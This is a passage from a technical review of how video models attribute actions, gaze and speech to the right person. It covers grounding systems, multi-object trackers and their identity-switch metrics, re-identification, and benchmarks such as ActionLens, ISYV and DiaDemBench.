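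*IAE-VTG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that finds only the time span and draws no boxes. In one of the paper's examples, the action ran from second 40 to second 62. An earlier system selected seconds 4 to 62 because the woman in question was visible for most of that time, while the new system selected 38 to 64.

The system first separates the nouns in the sentence from the verbs. For each short stretch of video, it compares the nouns with appearance features and the verbs with motion features. It then estimates which noun goes with which verb and computes a binding score between 0 and 1 for how well the stretch supports the combination. A candidate time span with confidence c and average binding score s can get a new confidence:

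c′ = c × (1 + 0.6s)

The system gives this boost only to the best-supported fifth of candidates in the longest category. During training, it also penalises candidates whose binding score does not match their general relevance to the sentence.

On the validation set of QVHighlights, a standard test of finding moments in video, the system's first choice overlapped the true span by at least 0.7 for 58.5% of sentences, compared with 56.1% without the additions. The rejection rate for sentences from the same dataset that didn't fit the video rose more, from 52.8% to 69.0%.

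Zhao and colleagues also changed one part of a true sentence at a time and kept the video fixed:

| Change | Sentences | Average fall in temporal overlap | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | 521 | 0.416 | 78.9% |
| Object | 869 | 0.447 | 81.2% |
| Relation | 488 | 0.410 | 77.3% |

The system is sensitive to these words, though it still accepted about one in five false sentences. There are no figures for the system without the additions, so the test doesn't show how much they contributed. The test also doesn't replace the person who acts with somebody else in the same clip, which is the change that matters most for attribution.

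There is reason to doubt that the system would do well on that, because it has only one set of appearance features and one set of motion features for each moment of the video, with no record of where in the picture either comes from. When the man picks up the phone beside the woman, the features for that moment can support "woman" and "picks up" equally well. The binding score can establish that a woman and a pick-up occur at the same time, but it cannot directly establish that she is the one picking up the phone.

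The system also did worse on sentences with several actions, finding the right span for 53.9% of them, compared with 58.1% of sentences with several people or objects. Zhao and colleagues say their additions don't replace reasoning about whole events. For a sentence in which one person sits down while another leaves, the system must match each of two nouns with the right verb, but it reduces each moment to a single binding score.

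### Answers that come with a location

Researchers have barely tested whether a model that correctly answers a question about a person also points to that person in the video. A model can answer correctly without doing so, because it can guess some actions from the setting. The benchmarks that come closest to testing this each cover only part of it.

NExT-GQA scores an answer together with the stretch of video that supports it. DEViL achieves 37.1% on this joint measure, and the next-best system in Gao and colleagues' comparison achieves 26.7%. The measure penalizes models that answer correctly from the wrong moment, but it can't detect when a model uses the right moment and the wrong person, since both people may be in view throughout.

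In Perception Test Grounded VideoQA, a system must answer each question with a track that locates its chosen object in the video. The test set has 1,859 questions about 932 videos. Park, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *SD-Track*, report the best result, a HOTA tracking score of 66.2. A system that took its answers directly from Qwen3.8-Max scored 46.5.

Many of the questions concern objects such as cups and cards, but the same errors could also happen with people. In one example, similar cups cross paths and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which receives one frame per second, twice boxes a different cup from the one it started with. The tracker SAM 3 receives ten frames per second and stays on the right cup, although its box shrinks when something hides part of the cup. Park and colleagues therefore let Gemini correct the size of the tracker's box only where the two boxes overlap by at least 0.3. If Gemini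 has moved to another cup, the overlap is usually too small, so the system keeps the tracker's box.

The same approach does far worse on SVAG-Bench, where the query describes an action and several individuals may be performing it. SD-Track scored 13.3 on HOTA there, the highest of the systems compared. The score doesn't separate choosing the wrong individual from missing one or losing track of it, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from attribution errors.

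## Following the same person through a video

A grounding system follows only the person a sentence describes. A multi-object tracker follows everyone in view and gives each person a number, such as 1 for the man at the table and 2 for the woman. Other software can then record each person's actions under their number. If the tracker swaps the two numbers, an error called an identity switch, every later action goes into the wrong person's record.

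### Detect, predict, match, update

The dominant method for many years has been tracking by detection, which repeats four steps on every frame:

1. A detector draws a box around each person, without regard to who they are.
2. The tracker predicts where each person it already follows should be by now, usually from their earlier position and speed.
3. It pairs the predictions with the new boxes.
4. It updates each paired track, starts a new track for any box left over, and usually keeps an unpaired track for a while in case the person reappears.

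SORT, a simple tracker from 2016, matches by position alone. It measures how much each prediction overlaps each box, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total overlap.

This works as long as people keep moving the way they were. Suppose the man and the woman walk towards each other, stop face to face and turn back. A tracker that assumes steady motion predicts that each will walk past the other. When they part, each prediction might overlap the right person's box by 0.2 and the other person's by 0.5. The total overlap is then 0.4 for the correct pairing and 1.0 for the swapped one, so the tracker exchanges their numbers.

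When a person moves fast, their box may barely overlap their box from the previous frame, which makes the two hard to match. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a survey, reports that enlarging the boxes before matching is highly effective in such footage. Larger boxes presumably also overlap more with neighbours' boxes, so this should help less in a crowd.

Many trackers therefore compare appearance as well. They compute a list of numbers from each person's image and prefer pairings in which the lists are similar. A green coat and a grey shirt are easy to tell apart this way, but two players in the same kit are not.

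Occlusion, when something blocks a person from view, removes both cues. The detector finds no box for the hidden person, so the tracker relies only on its own prediction of the person's position, which gets worse with every frame. ByteTrack reduces these gaps by also matching boxes with low detection confidence, since these often contain a partly hidden person. OC-SORT corrects the errors that build up while a person is out of sight.

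Newer systems learn the matching instead of following fixed rules. They keep a list of numbers for each person, called a track query, and use attention to update it from the boxes in the current frame. *PI-MOT* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can blend two people together. Each track divides its attention among the available boxes, so if the man stands in front of the woman and the detector finds only him, both tracks put all their weight on his box. The woman's track then absorbs his appearance and may follow him when they separate.

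PI-MOT also works out how strongly the box matches each track compared with the other tracks. If the split is 0.8 for the man's track and 0.2 for the woman's, these become their confidence values, c:

updated track = c × (track updated from this frame) + (1 − c) × (stored memory)

The woman's track now takes 80% of its content from memory. The system also updates that memory more slowly when confidence is low, so a few frames in which she is behind the man corrupt it less.

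### Three ways to score a swap

The oldest of the three common scores is MOTA. As *Occlusion-Aware SORT* (2026) describes it, MOTA combines missed detections, false detections and identity switches:

MOTA = 1 − (missed boxes + false boxes + identity switches) / true boxes

IDF1 instead pairs each track with at most one person for the whole video, choosing the pairing that makes the most boxes correct:

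IDF1 = 2 × boxes under the right identity / (true boxes + predicted boxes)

HOTA combines two measures. Detection accuracy is the number of correct boxes divided by the total of correct, missed and false boxes. For each correct box, association accuracy takes the person in the box and the track it belongs to, and divides the number of boxes they share by the number that belong to either. It then averages the result over all correct boxes.

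HOTA = √(detection accuracy × association accuracy)

The final score is an average over stricter and looser definitions of a correct box, according to *Beyond the Image Plane* (2026).

Suppose two people are in view for 100 frames each, and a tracker draws all 200 boxes perfectly but swaps the two identities after frame 50. That makes two identity switches, one per person, so MOTA is 1 − 2/200 = 0.99. However the tracks are matched to people, only 100 boxes have the right identity, so IDF1 is 2 × 100/(200 + 200) = 0.50. HOTA combines detection accuracy, which is 1 here, with association accuracy. Each person shares 50 boxes with each track, out of 150 that belong to either, so association accuracy is 1/3 and HOTA is √(1 × 1/3), or about 0.58.

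The scores depend differently on how long a swap lasts:

| Swap | Frames per person under the wrong identity | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After frame 50, never corrected | 50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| After frame 90, never corrected | 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| For two frames, then corrected | 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

MOTA is lowest for the swap that does the least harm, because exchanging the identities back counts as two more switches. But no score in the table reflects what people are doing. If the man picks up the phone during the two swapped frames, the system attributes the action to the woman, even though the video has an IDF1 of 0.98.

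Real trackers show the same gap between MOTA and the other scores. *LiAM-SAM* (Francisco, D'Amico and colleagues, 2026) reports that on videos of dancers, ByteTrack scores 89.6 out of 100 on MOTA but 53.9 on IDF1 and 47.7 on HOTA. *SAMOFT* (2026), a method that adds pixel-level motion to existing trackers, raised OC-SORT's IDF1 on this footage by 11.3 points and its MOTA by only 2.0.

Counting identity switches directly is no more reliable. In *DOA-SORT* (2026), ByteTrack made fewer switches than the paper's new tracker but scored 3.89 points lower on IDF1. One uncorrected switch can put the wrong identity on the rest of a track, which can do more harm than several brief switches that may affect only a few frames.

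### Crowds, dancers and players

MOT20, DanceTrack and SportsMOT make tracking hard in different ways. *Beyond the Survey* (2026) describes MOT20 as eight scenes of dense crowds filmed by fixed cameras. DanceTrack has 100 videos, mostly of group dancing, in which people who look alike cross paths and change direction suddenly. SportsMOT has 240 clips of basketball, volleyball and football, with fast movement and players in matching kit.

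The table lists the highest HOTA found for each, all from 2026. The MOT20 result comes from HyperSSM, a tracker presented in *Hypergraph-State Collaborative Reasoning for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026).

| Test | Main difficulty | Best HOTA | System | PI-MOT, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOT20 | People hide one another | 65.2 | HyperSSM | 62.5 |
| DanceTrack | Similar looks, irregular movement | 79.6 | LiAM-SAM | 70.7 |
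| SportsMOT | Speed, matching kit | 81.8 | LiAM-SAM | 77.0 |

Progress on DanceTrack has been quick. The best system from 2025 in Francisco and colleagues' comparison scored 74.1, and ByteTrack, from 2022, scored 47.7.

On DanceTrack, LiAM-SAM has a detection accuracy of 87.3 and an association accuracy of 72.6, so finding the dancers is easier than keeping them apart. *GateMOT* (2026) scored 62.8 on MOT20, with a detection accuracy of 61.9 and an association accuracy of 64.1, so in dense crowds, missing people is at least as big a problem as confusing them.

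These scores are high for a difficult task, but they still leave many errors. LiAM-SAM's IDF1 on DanceTrack is 83.6, so about one box in six is missing, false or under the wrong identity. A record of who did what based on its tracks would probably assign some actions to the wrong dancer.

### Trackers that follow outlines

LiAM-SAM builds on SAM 2, a Meta model that outlines an object and follows it by comparing each new frame with stored images of that object. When two people stand close together, outlines separate them better than boxes do. SAM 2's successor, *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), can track everything that fits a description, given only a short phrase such as "player in white".

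SAM 3 detects all matching objects in each frame, moves the existing outlines forward to that frame, and pairs the two sets by overlap. Carion and colleagues note that this pairing can go wrong in crowds, so they added safeguards. The system delays its output by 15 frames, about half a second, and discards new tracks that the detector doesn't confirm in at least half of those frames. If two tracks repeatedly match the same detection, it removes the newer one. It also periodically replaces a track's outline with a confident new detection to keep the stored images from drifting.

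On three collections of video, SAM 3 scored between 58.0 and 69.9 on a version of the tracking metric HOTA adapted to phrases, and people scored between 70.5 and 78.4. The model's scores were 82% to 89% of the human scores. They cover objects of all kinds in clips of up to 30 seconds, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the model follows people in a crowd.

SAM 3 tracks each object separately, without sharing information between them, which is a particular weakness in crowds. Nothing in the tracking step itself stops two tracks from following the same person. The computation also grows with every object. Carion and colleagues report near real-time speed for about five objects on one high-end processor, and needed eight processors for 64 objects. Meta's update, *SAM 3.1*, processes the objects together and runs about seven times faster with 128 of them. Meta also says it is more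 accurate in crowded scenes.

Stored images also cause identity switches. *SAMIDARE* (2026) describes how this happens when one player passes in front of another. The outline of the player behind spreads onto the one in front, the tracker saves that frame as an example of the player behind, and the track later follows the wrong player. Because its record of the player's appearance is now wrong, the tracker may not recover even when the two are far apart again.

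Francisco and colleagues try to keep such frames out of the memory. When two outlines overlap strongly, LiAM-SAM compares the recent paths of the two tracks. If the paths are nearly identical, both tracks are probably on the same person, and the system removes the newer one. If the paths differ, two people have met, and the system continues the track whose confidence has dropped more but saves nothing from that frame.

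Adding this check to a version that already had the system's other memory improvements reduced identity switches from 13,407 to 1,456 on DanceTrack's validation videos and from 14,278 to 547 on SportsMOT. The full system runs at only about five frames per second with four people and two with thirty, so it suits recorded footage better than live monitoring.

People in identical clothing remain hard to tell apart when they also move in step. *SENTRY* (2026) calls dense crowds of this kind a critical but under-examined failure case for trackers built on SAM 2. In a marching column or a line of riot police, for example, neither appearance nor movement does much to distinguish one person from the next.

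### A tracking error inside a benchmark

Tracking errors can also get into the tests used to measure attribution. Faure and colleagues encountered such errors while building *ActionLens*. In one of its tests, a red box marks a person for four to ten seconds, and the task is to identify how their action changes, for example from standing to bending. To draw the box, the team first linked AVA's annotations from one second to the next with a simple tracker that required an overlap score of 0.7.

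The tracker drifted between people who were close together. In the third round of checks, reviewers marked 54.5% of the transition questions unanswerable. That round covered only 50 questions across all the tests, so the percentage is imprecise, but the problem was clearly common.

If the box starts on a seated woman and moves to a man standing beside her, the labels record one person who sits and then stands. The question's "correct" answer is then that the person stood up, although nobody did, and a model that followed the woman properly would be marked wrong.

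AVA's boxes are one second apart, which probably made the problem worse. Someone who takes two steps in that time may no longer overlap their own earlier box, while a neighbour who moves into their place overlaps it well.

Faure and colleagues first rejected any track whose box jumped by more than 15% of the frame within a second. They then found that they hadn't needed a tracker, because AVA's files already contained an identity number for each person. The team had mistaken that column for a confidence value. Grouping the boxes by these numbers removed the drift.

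The mistake also matters for other benchmarks that generate questions from automatic tracks, because some apparent model errors may be errors in the answer key. These will be most frequent in the crowded scenes where attribution is hardest.

### Recognising someone after a cut

The tracking described so far depends on continuity from one frame to the next, which is lost when the video cuts to another camera or the person is out of view for a long time. The system then needs re-identification, which means deciding whether two images from different times or cameras show the same person. The usual method computes a list of numbers for each image and accepts a match if the distance between the two lists is below a threshold.

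A strict matching threshold splits one person into several identities, and a loose one merges several people into one. Merging is worse for attribution because it adds someone else's actions to a person's record, while splitting only leaves the record incomplete.

Clothes are a good cue within one scene but a misleading one across several, because people change them and different people wear the same ones. *VELOCITI* tests whether a model recognises one person across two events, but only within ten seconds. *I Seek You in Videos* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests longer gaps. Its benchmark, ISYV, has 1,377 clips from films and television, which average about 50 seconds and often have many cuts. Each clip comes with a picture of one person and a question about that person.

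In some of the pictures, the person wears different clothes than in the clip. To get these pictures, the team either altered the person's clothes, hair or pose with an image editor or used face recognition to find the same character elsewhere in the film or series. At least three annotators checked each question.

The table shows accuracy by question type. The last column is for a 7-billion-parameter model that Gao and colleagues trained for the task.

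| Question type | Humans | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | ISYV model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who, what and in which shot | 96.3% | 85.9% | 49.6% | 62.2% |
| Same person in other clothes or another place | 95.0% | 65.9% | 37.6% | 61.7% |
| Small details | 96.9% | 66.3% | 46.3% | 60.0% |
| Gaze, dialogue and social exchange | 96.1% | 80.6% | 66.7% | 37.2% |
| Path within and across shots | 90.8% | 41.0% | 22.6% | 50.2% |
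| Causes and intentions | 97.0% | 82.3% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| All questions | 95.1% | 67.1% | 45.5% | 57.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 20 points when the person's clothes or surroundings changed and 45 when it had to trace their movements. The change of clothes barely affected people's scores. GPT-5.2 was better at explaining why someone acted than at identifying who they were and which shot they appeared in, which would be odd if it had to find the person before explaining their behaviour. It may often infer a motive from the story as a whole. The resulting answer is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the person in the picture had that motive.

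Many models made little use of the picture. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with a written description, the accuracy of three open models fell by only 0.7 to 2.8 points. Differences this small suggest that these models get little from a face beyond what a description of hair and clothing would give them, though Gao and colleagues conclude that text can't replace the image. Models also sometimes treat the picture as the last frame of the video, which leaves the question without a clear subject.

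Frame sampling explains some of the errors. Every model received 32 frames per clip, or one every 1.6 seconds at the average length, so short shots could be missed. When the team gave their own model 16 frames, its accuracy fell from 57.0% to 34.5%. With 64 frames it scored 56.6%, but it had been trained only on 32, so other models might still benefit from more.

The comparison between models also needs some caution. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had an advantage because it wrote the scene descriptions that the team used to generate the questions. The ISYV model trained on 75,000 examples from the same process. People scored at least 90% on every type of question without either advantage.

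### Building a record of each character

A user doesn't always have a picture of the person to follow. *As the Story Unfolds* (Gui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects examples of each character's face and voice while it processes a film. It stores them in a bank with an entry for each character, and adds the character's name once the dialogue reveals it.

For each shot, the system works as follows:

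1. SAM 3 finds and follows the faces. The system groups tracks with similar faces, but never two that appear in the same frame, since these must be different people.
2. It matches voices to faces by comparing speech with lip movements.
3. It compares each face with the average face of every entry in the bank and accepts the closest one if the distance is below 0.55. If none is close enough, it tries the voice, with a stricter limit of 0.25. If that fails too, it creates a new entry.
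4. When somebody says a name, a language model that can process the video decides which face it belongs to. Coloured boxes mark the faces, and each subtitle carries the colour of its speaker.
5. Each entry takes the name it has received most often. If two entries claim the same name, the one with more votes keeps it.

If the system mistakenly gives Anna's name to the woman beside her in one scene, votes from later scenes can correct the error. The system can also name a character long after they first appear. In *Juno*, the heroine is in the first shot, but nobody names her for 7.2 minutes.

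Gui and colleagues compared the bank with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 20 films. The bank ended up with the right name and face for 63.0% of the five leading characters in each film, and Gemini for 44.0%. For the top 15 characters, the figures were 48.2% and 34.9%. They also measured how closely the period in which a system correctly identifies a character matches the period in which a viewer would. With that period counted from the character's first appearance, the bank scored 84.9 out of 100 and Gemini 49.1.

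Gemini could process the whole film at once, while the bank had to work shot by shot, so the result is good evidence for storing visual examples. But Gemini doesn't normally output groups of faces. The team had to ask it for moments when each character was clearly visible and extract the faces from those, which may have lowered its score.

Gemini was better at the single step of linking a name to a face in a short clip. It answered 82.5% of 1,582 questions from 30 films correctly, compared with 72.8% for the much smaller model inside the bank. To check whether Gemini was remembering the films, the team wrote 159 questions about four films released after its training ended. Gemini still scored 80.5%, while the smaller model fell to 64.8%. Scores from guessing also fell, so the new clips were harder.

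Both models often gave an absent person's name to somebody in view, an error similar to outlining somebody when nobody fits the description. In 183 of the 1,582 questions, the named person was not among the visible faces, so the right answer was "none". Based on the published accuracies, Gemini gave that answer in about 50 of those cases and the smaller model in 17, and most of their wrong answers named somebody in view. On the new films, however, Gemini was right in 23 of 25 such cases, so this error may depend on the film or on how the questions were built. To reduce the problem, the bank uses another language model to remove names that probably refer to people off screen.

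Large casts are still hard. *Four Weddings and a Funeral* has more than 50 named characters among hundreds of recurring faces, and in *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* background characters disrupt the grouping. This method also relies on the frequent close-ups that films give their main characters. A fixed security camera may never record a clear face, and without a soundtrack the system can't use voices instead.

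## Who did it to whom, who is looking and who is speaking

A system can track a man and a woman without an identity switch and still reverse what happens between them. "The man pushes the woman" and "the woman pushes the man" contain the same people and the same verb. To tell them apart, a model needs to bind each person to a role in the push, one as its agent and the other as its recipient. If it only links the man, the woman and the push, it can't determine who pushed whom.

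The number of possible answers also grows quickly with the number of people. If five people are in view, there are five candidates for who picked up a phone, but 5 × 4 = 20 possible pairs of agent and recipient for a push. A single frame often leaves it unclear who is acting on whom. Halfway through a handover, both people have a hand on the phone, and the frame doesn't show who had it first.

### The same words in a different order

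*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is an early test of such reversals that uses still photographs. Each of its 400 examples has two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model rates how well each caption fits each photograph. It earns a point on the main measure, the group score, only if both correct pairings get higher ratings than both wrong ones. Random ratings would achieve this 16.7% of the time.

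The best model in 2022 scored 14.5%, while people scored 85.5%. Models have since improved a great deal. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports 69.75% for GPT-4.1, and *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reports 62.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open model.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score underrates models. They instead add up a model's ratings of the two correct picture-caption pairs and check whether the total exceeds that of the two wrong pairs. GPT-4.1 then scores 91.4%, which they present as the first result above human performance. But guessing would score 50% on this easier measure, and the human figure comes from the stricter group score. The easier measure also requires two pictures and two captions, whereas someone asking a model about a video usually has one video and one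 claim.

Winoground is only indirect evidence about people, because many of its captions concern objects or quantities. Its closest match to multi-person video is a small group of examples in which both photographs come from the same series and usually show the same people. Most of the 2022 models scored 0% on these examples and the best scored 13.0%, while humans scored 91.3%. Bhattacharya leaves a breakdown by example type to later work, so we can't tell from the newer Qwen score how much this weakness has shrunk.

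### Two people with different roles

The interaction test in *ActionLens* moves the problem to video. It has 1,611 questions about two highlighted people, one of whom talks while the other listens. Each is also doing something visible that the other is not. For one of the examples Faure and colleagues give, the options could look like this:

| Option | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Talks while throwing | Listens while watching |
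| Roles swapped | Listens while throwing | Talks while watching |
| Visible actions swapped | Talks while watching | Listens while throwing |
| Another action from the scene | Talks while carrying | Listens while watching |

About a fifth of the questions lack the last option because the scene has too few other actions, so guessing would score 26.7%. The best open model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 77.3% on the full set. On a sample of 250 questions, people scored 92.8%, Qwen3.5-27B 76.4%, GPT-5.2 70.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 27.6%, about the same as guessing. These scores come from prompts that asked for the answer directly. Asking Qwen3.5-27B to reason first lowered its score.

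A model could score 50% without identifying the talker. If it matches each visible action to the right person, it can reject every wrong option except the one with swapped roles, then guess between the remaining two. Qwen3.5-27B scores much higher, so it must be getting some information about who is talking. Part of this may come from the wording, since "listens while watching" is a more natural combination than "talks while watching". Qwen3.5-9B scored 49.3% without any video.

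The clips are silent, so the model has to infer who is talking from mouths, gestures and posture. Faure and colleagues planned a separate test of who was talking and who was listening, but dropped it because muted video doesn't show this reliably. They caution against reading the interaction score as a measure of speaker identification. The interaction test also reveals little about whether a model can tell who pushed whom, because its only directed roles are talking and listening. The violent clips in *A³Bench* come closer to testing that.

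### Who is watching someone

Where people look often changes the meaning of what they do. If a man's shoulder hits a woman's, he may have meant to do it if he was looking straight at her beforehand, but probably didn't if he was reading his phone. Gaze also helps identify whom a speaker is addressing. "Put that down" could be meant for anyone in the room until you see who the speaker is looking at.

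*ActionLens* has 896 questions that ask which of two people, one in a red box and one in a blue box, is watching someone. The answer is red, blue, both or neither, and all four are equally common, so chance is 25%. GPT-5.2 had the best score of any model, 47.2% on a sample of 250 questions, where people scored 89.6%. Qwen3.5-27B had the best score on the full set, 43.3%.

Each question combines two yes-or-no judgements, one per person. If these are independent, a score of 47.2% means that GPT-5.2 judged each person correctly about 69% of the time (0.69 × 0.69 ≈ 0.47). The same calculation gives about 95% for humans. So GPT-5.2 picks up some information about gaze, but not reliably enough to support a claim about what anyone in the video was looking at.

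Small differences between models mean little on this test. Gemma-4-31B scored 42.0% with the video and 46.0% without it, which is hard to explain when the four answers are equally common.

AVA's labels don't record whom a person is watching, so even a perfect score would leave that question, the most useful one, unanswered. Every question in Faure and colleagues' first batch nevertheless had "red watches blue" as its answer. They then asked only the weaker question of whether each person is watching someone, and kept only scenes with at most two people. In such a scene, a person is most likely watching the other one, but could also be watching someone off camera.

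### Matching voices to faces

Software uses two methods to work out who is speaking. Active-speaker detection follows each face, compares its mouth movements with the audio from the same moments, and scores how likely that person is to be speaking in each frame. Speaker diarisation usually works from the audio alone. It splits a recording where the voice changes and groups the stretches that sound like the same person, producing a list such as "speaker 1 from 0 to 4 seconds, speaker 2 from 4 to 6 seconds".

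Neither diarisation nor active-speaker detection is enough for a full account of a conversation. Diarisation can establish that two remarks came from the same voice, but not which person in the picture it belongs to. Active-speaker detection can identify the speaker's face, but it has no face to compare with the voice when the speaker turns away or leaves the shot. According to *Revisiting Active Speaker Detection* (2025), the best detectors are nearly perfect on film clips but do much worse with crowds, background noise and less common languages.

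*HumanVBench* (2026) uses clips of up to 30 seconds to test how well general models connect speech with people. In its active-speaker task, boxes and letters mark the people, and the options include "more than one speaker" and "no active speaker".

| Task | Chance | Qwen3-VL (no sound) | Qwen2.5-Omni | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose apparent age and gender fit the voice | 42.8% | 71.1% | 71.1% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 96.0% |
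| Who is speaking | 23.6% | 65.8% | 48.4% | 80.6% | 78.7% | 96.1% |
| When sound and picture begin to match | 33.3% | 34.3% | 27.0% | 57.7% | 72.3% | 87.0% |
| What the person is saying | 25.0% | 22.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

Both Gemini models, from 2025, recognised the words as well as people did but were more than 15 points behind them at picking the speaker. Qwen2.5-Omni, which receives the audio, was worse at picking the speaker than Qwen3-VL, which doesn't, so an open model that has the audio may not use it well. Qwen3-VL scored 71.1% on the first task, so a model can often match a voice to a person without hearing it, perhaps by choosing someone whose mouth is moving.

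The answers to the active-speaker questions come partly from an automatic detector. It counts someone as speaking if their face scores positive for more than 12 frames in a row, but reverses the label if the estimated age or gender of the voice clearly doesn't fit the face. That rule could count a woman with a deep voice as silent. Humans scored 96.1%, which suggests that such mistakes are rare in this test, but the same rule would be risky in a system that decides who said something.

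### Who said what in current models

Ji, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the newest scores in *DiaCap*, published in November. They used DiaDemBench, a set of 1,039 clips from *DiaDem* (2026) with a transcript and speaker description for every utterance. They added start and end times, and they blurred the subtitles in 598 clips so that models had to rely on the sound. They trained their own system, DiaCap, from Qwen3-Omni.

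| Model | Speaker score | Speaker score with the correct transcript supplied | Utterances with start and end within 0.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiaCap | 71.7 | 81.1 | 76.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.9 | 80.9 | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.2 | 80.1 | 23.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 66.8 | 71.3 | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 52.8 | 55.3 | 22.5% |

The speaker score measures how often a model attributes an utterance to the right person, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 4 Argon scored ten points higher when given the correct words, so mishearing explains part of the shortfall. Even then, about one utterance in five was still not attributed to the right person. There is no human score for comparison, and some of the errors may be the judge's.

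The score also gives more weight to people who talk a lot. Ji and colleagues note that getting minor speakers right adds little to the score, which matters if someone who speaks only once makes a threat.

Poor timing could cause some wrong attributions. If a model places a remark a second late and the video has since cut to another face, the model can assign the remark to the wrong person. Ji and colleagues also show cases where small, distant faces led their system to split one utterance between two people, and cases where it missed speech that overlapped with someone else's.

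Some open models barely match faces to voices. Jung, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Ordinal-Matching Bias in Audio-Visual LLMs*, made videos in which four to six animals each say the name of one country. With four animals, Qwen3-Omni correctly identified what a given animal said in 25.9% of cases, close to the 25% expected by chance. In 68.4% of cases, it gave the answer expected from pairing the words, in the order they were spoken, with the animals in reading order across the screen. Two other open models had similar results, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 95.6% and 98.1% in all versions of the test.

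To check the cause, the team changed the animals' position codes inside the open models without moving anything in the picture. The answers changed to match the new codes. Assouel and colleagues similarly swapped the position indices of two shapes. With the animal pictures, the shortcut ties words to places in the wrong order.

Brief training on 400 videos of people, in which screen position and speaking order were unrelated, raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy with four animals from 26.9% to 97.0%. The model must already have been receiving the information it needed before this training, at least in these simple videos, where every speaker stays in view and nobody talks over anyone else. Gemini's near-perfect score has the same limitation, so the results on DiaDemBench are a better guide to ordinary footage.

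Software that works from audio alone, including some that drafts police reports, cannot use faces to identify who is speaking. Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *M3-SLU* that models given recorded conversations often identify what was said but not who said it. One reason, according to *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), is that leading speech models guess the speaker from the words instead of the voice. Such a model could attribute an angry sentence to whoever has sounded angry so far.

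### A threat from off camera

Suppose a camera shows only the man at the table. He sits still with his mouth closed and looks past the camera. Somebody behind it says, "I'll break your arm." A model summarises the clip as "The man threatens to break someone's arm."

| Step | What the model should establish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing the words | "I'll break your arm" | Correct |
| Timing the remark | It falls within the shot of the man | Correct |
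| Grouping the voices | This voice is not the man's | Correct |
| Linking the voice to a person | The speaker is nobody in view | Wrong: the model chose the man |

The model made its mistake in linking the voice to a person. It chose the man, the only candidate in the picture, when the speaker was out of view. An active-speaker detector could have caught the mistake, because the man's lips don't move during the speech.

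A general model may not receive enough frames to make that check. At one frame per second, it gets about two images of the man's face during a two-second threat. *HumanOmni-Speaker* (2026) argues that such sparse sampling loses the lip movements a model needs, and proposes a system that takes in 25 frames per second and compresses the changes between them.

The same false summary can also result from grouping voices incorrectly. If the man says "calm down" just before the threat and the system groups both remarks under one voice, correctly matching "calm down" to his lips will attach the threat to him too. Better lip matching on his own remark would not help. A reviewer would need the intermediate record of voices and faces to tell the two cases apart.

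Some researchers already treat off-screen speech as a separate case. Under the labelling instructions for *CAST-Bench* (2026), a test for generated video, an off-screen narrator counts as a separate speaker and must not be merged with an on-screen character. Ji and colleagues have their system describe unseen speakers by voice alone. They also gave it extra training on clips in which speech begins over a shot of a silent person and the speaker appears later. But the overall scores on DiaDemBench and *HumanVBench* don't show how often a model attributes an unseen person's words to someone on screen.

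This gap matters most for body-worn cameras, because the wearer's voice is often the clearest but the wearer is almost never in the picture. *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding* (2026) found a related problem in first-person footage, where models described sounds that fitted what was visible even when the actual audio was different.

In the example, the model also got the direction of the threat wrong. The words "your arm" were probably meant for the man, who was looking towards the voice. The summary therefore attributes the threat to the person who probably received it.

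## What reduces the errors

Faure and colleagues tried changing the number of frames a model receives and the wording of the prompt on *ActionLens*. These are the easiest things to change, but neither reliably reduced the errors.

### More frames and longer reasoning

When three models received between 1 and 64 frames per clip, average accuracy levelled off at 8 to 16 frames, and going from 32 to 64 added almost nothing. Most clips last five seconds, so eight frames is already more than one per second.

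Below that level the models differed. Between 1 and 8 frames, Qwen3.5-4B gained 25.3 points on the actor test and 10.7 on interactions. InternVL3.5-8B averaged 57.8% with one frame and 57.6% with 32, although Faure and colleagues write that all three models improved substantially. Despite the flat average, its score for noticing that an action changes had risen from 40.2% to 63.4% by eight frames, while its score for naming two things one person does at once fell from 71.4% with one frame to 65.5% with 32.

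Extra frames help when the model has too few to show who is acting, as is common in fast footage, but they help little once the frames show the action. In *VideoACE*, a closer second look at the video helped most with questions about who acted.

The prompting experiment compared asking for a direct answer with two instructions to reason first, "step by step" and "plan and solve". "Plan and solve" asks for a plan before the answer. Each cell gives the accuracy for the three prompts in that order, on 250 questions per test.

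| Model | Actor test | Interactions | Gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.0 / 67.6 / 64.4 | 76.4 / 60.8 / 39.6 | 39.6 / 44.4 / 46.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 67.2 / 70.0 / 64.0 | 66.8 / 51.6 / 49.6 | 33.6 / 40.8 / 42.4 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 60.4 / 59.6 / 52.4 | 46.8 / 50.0 / 50.0 | 23.6 / 25.2 / 34.0 |

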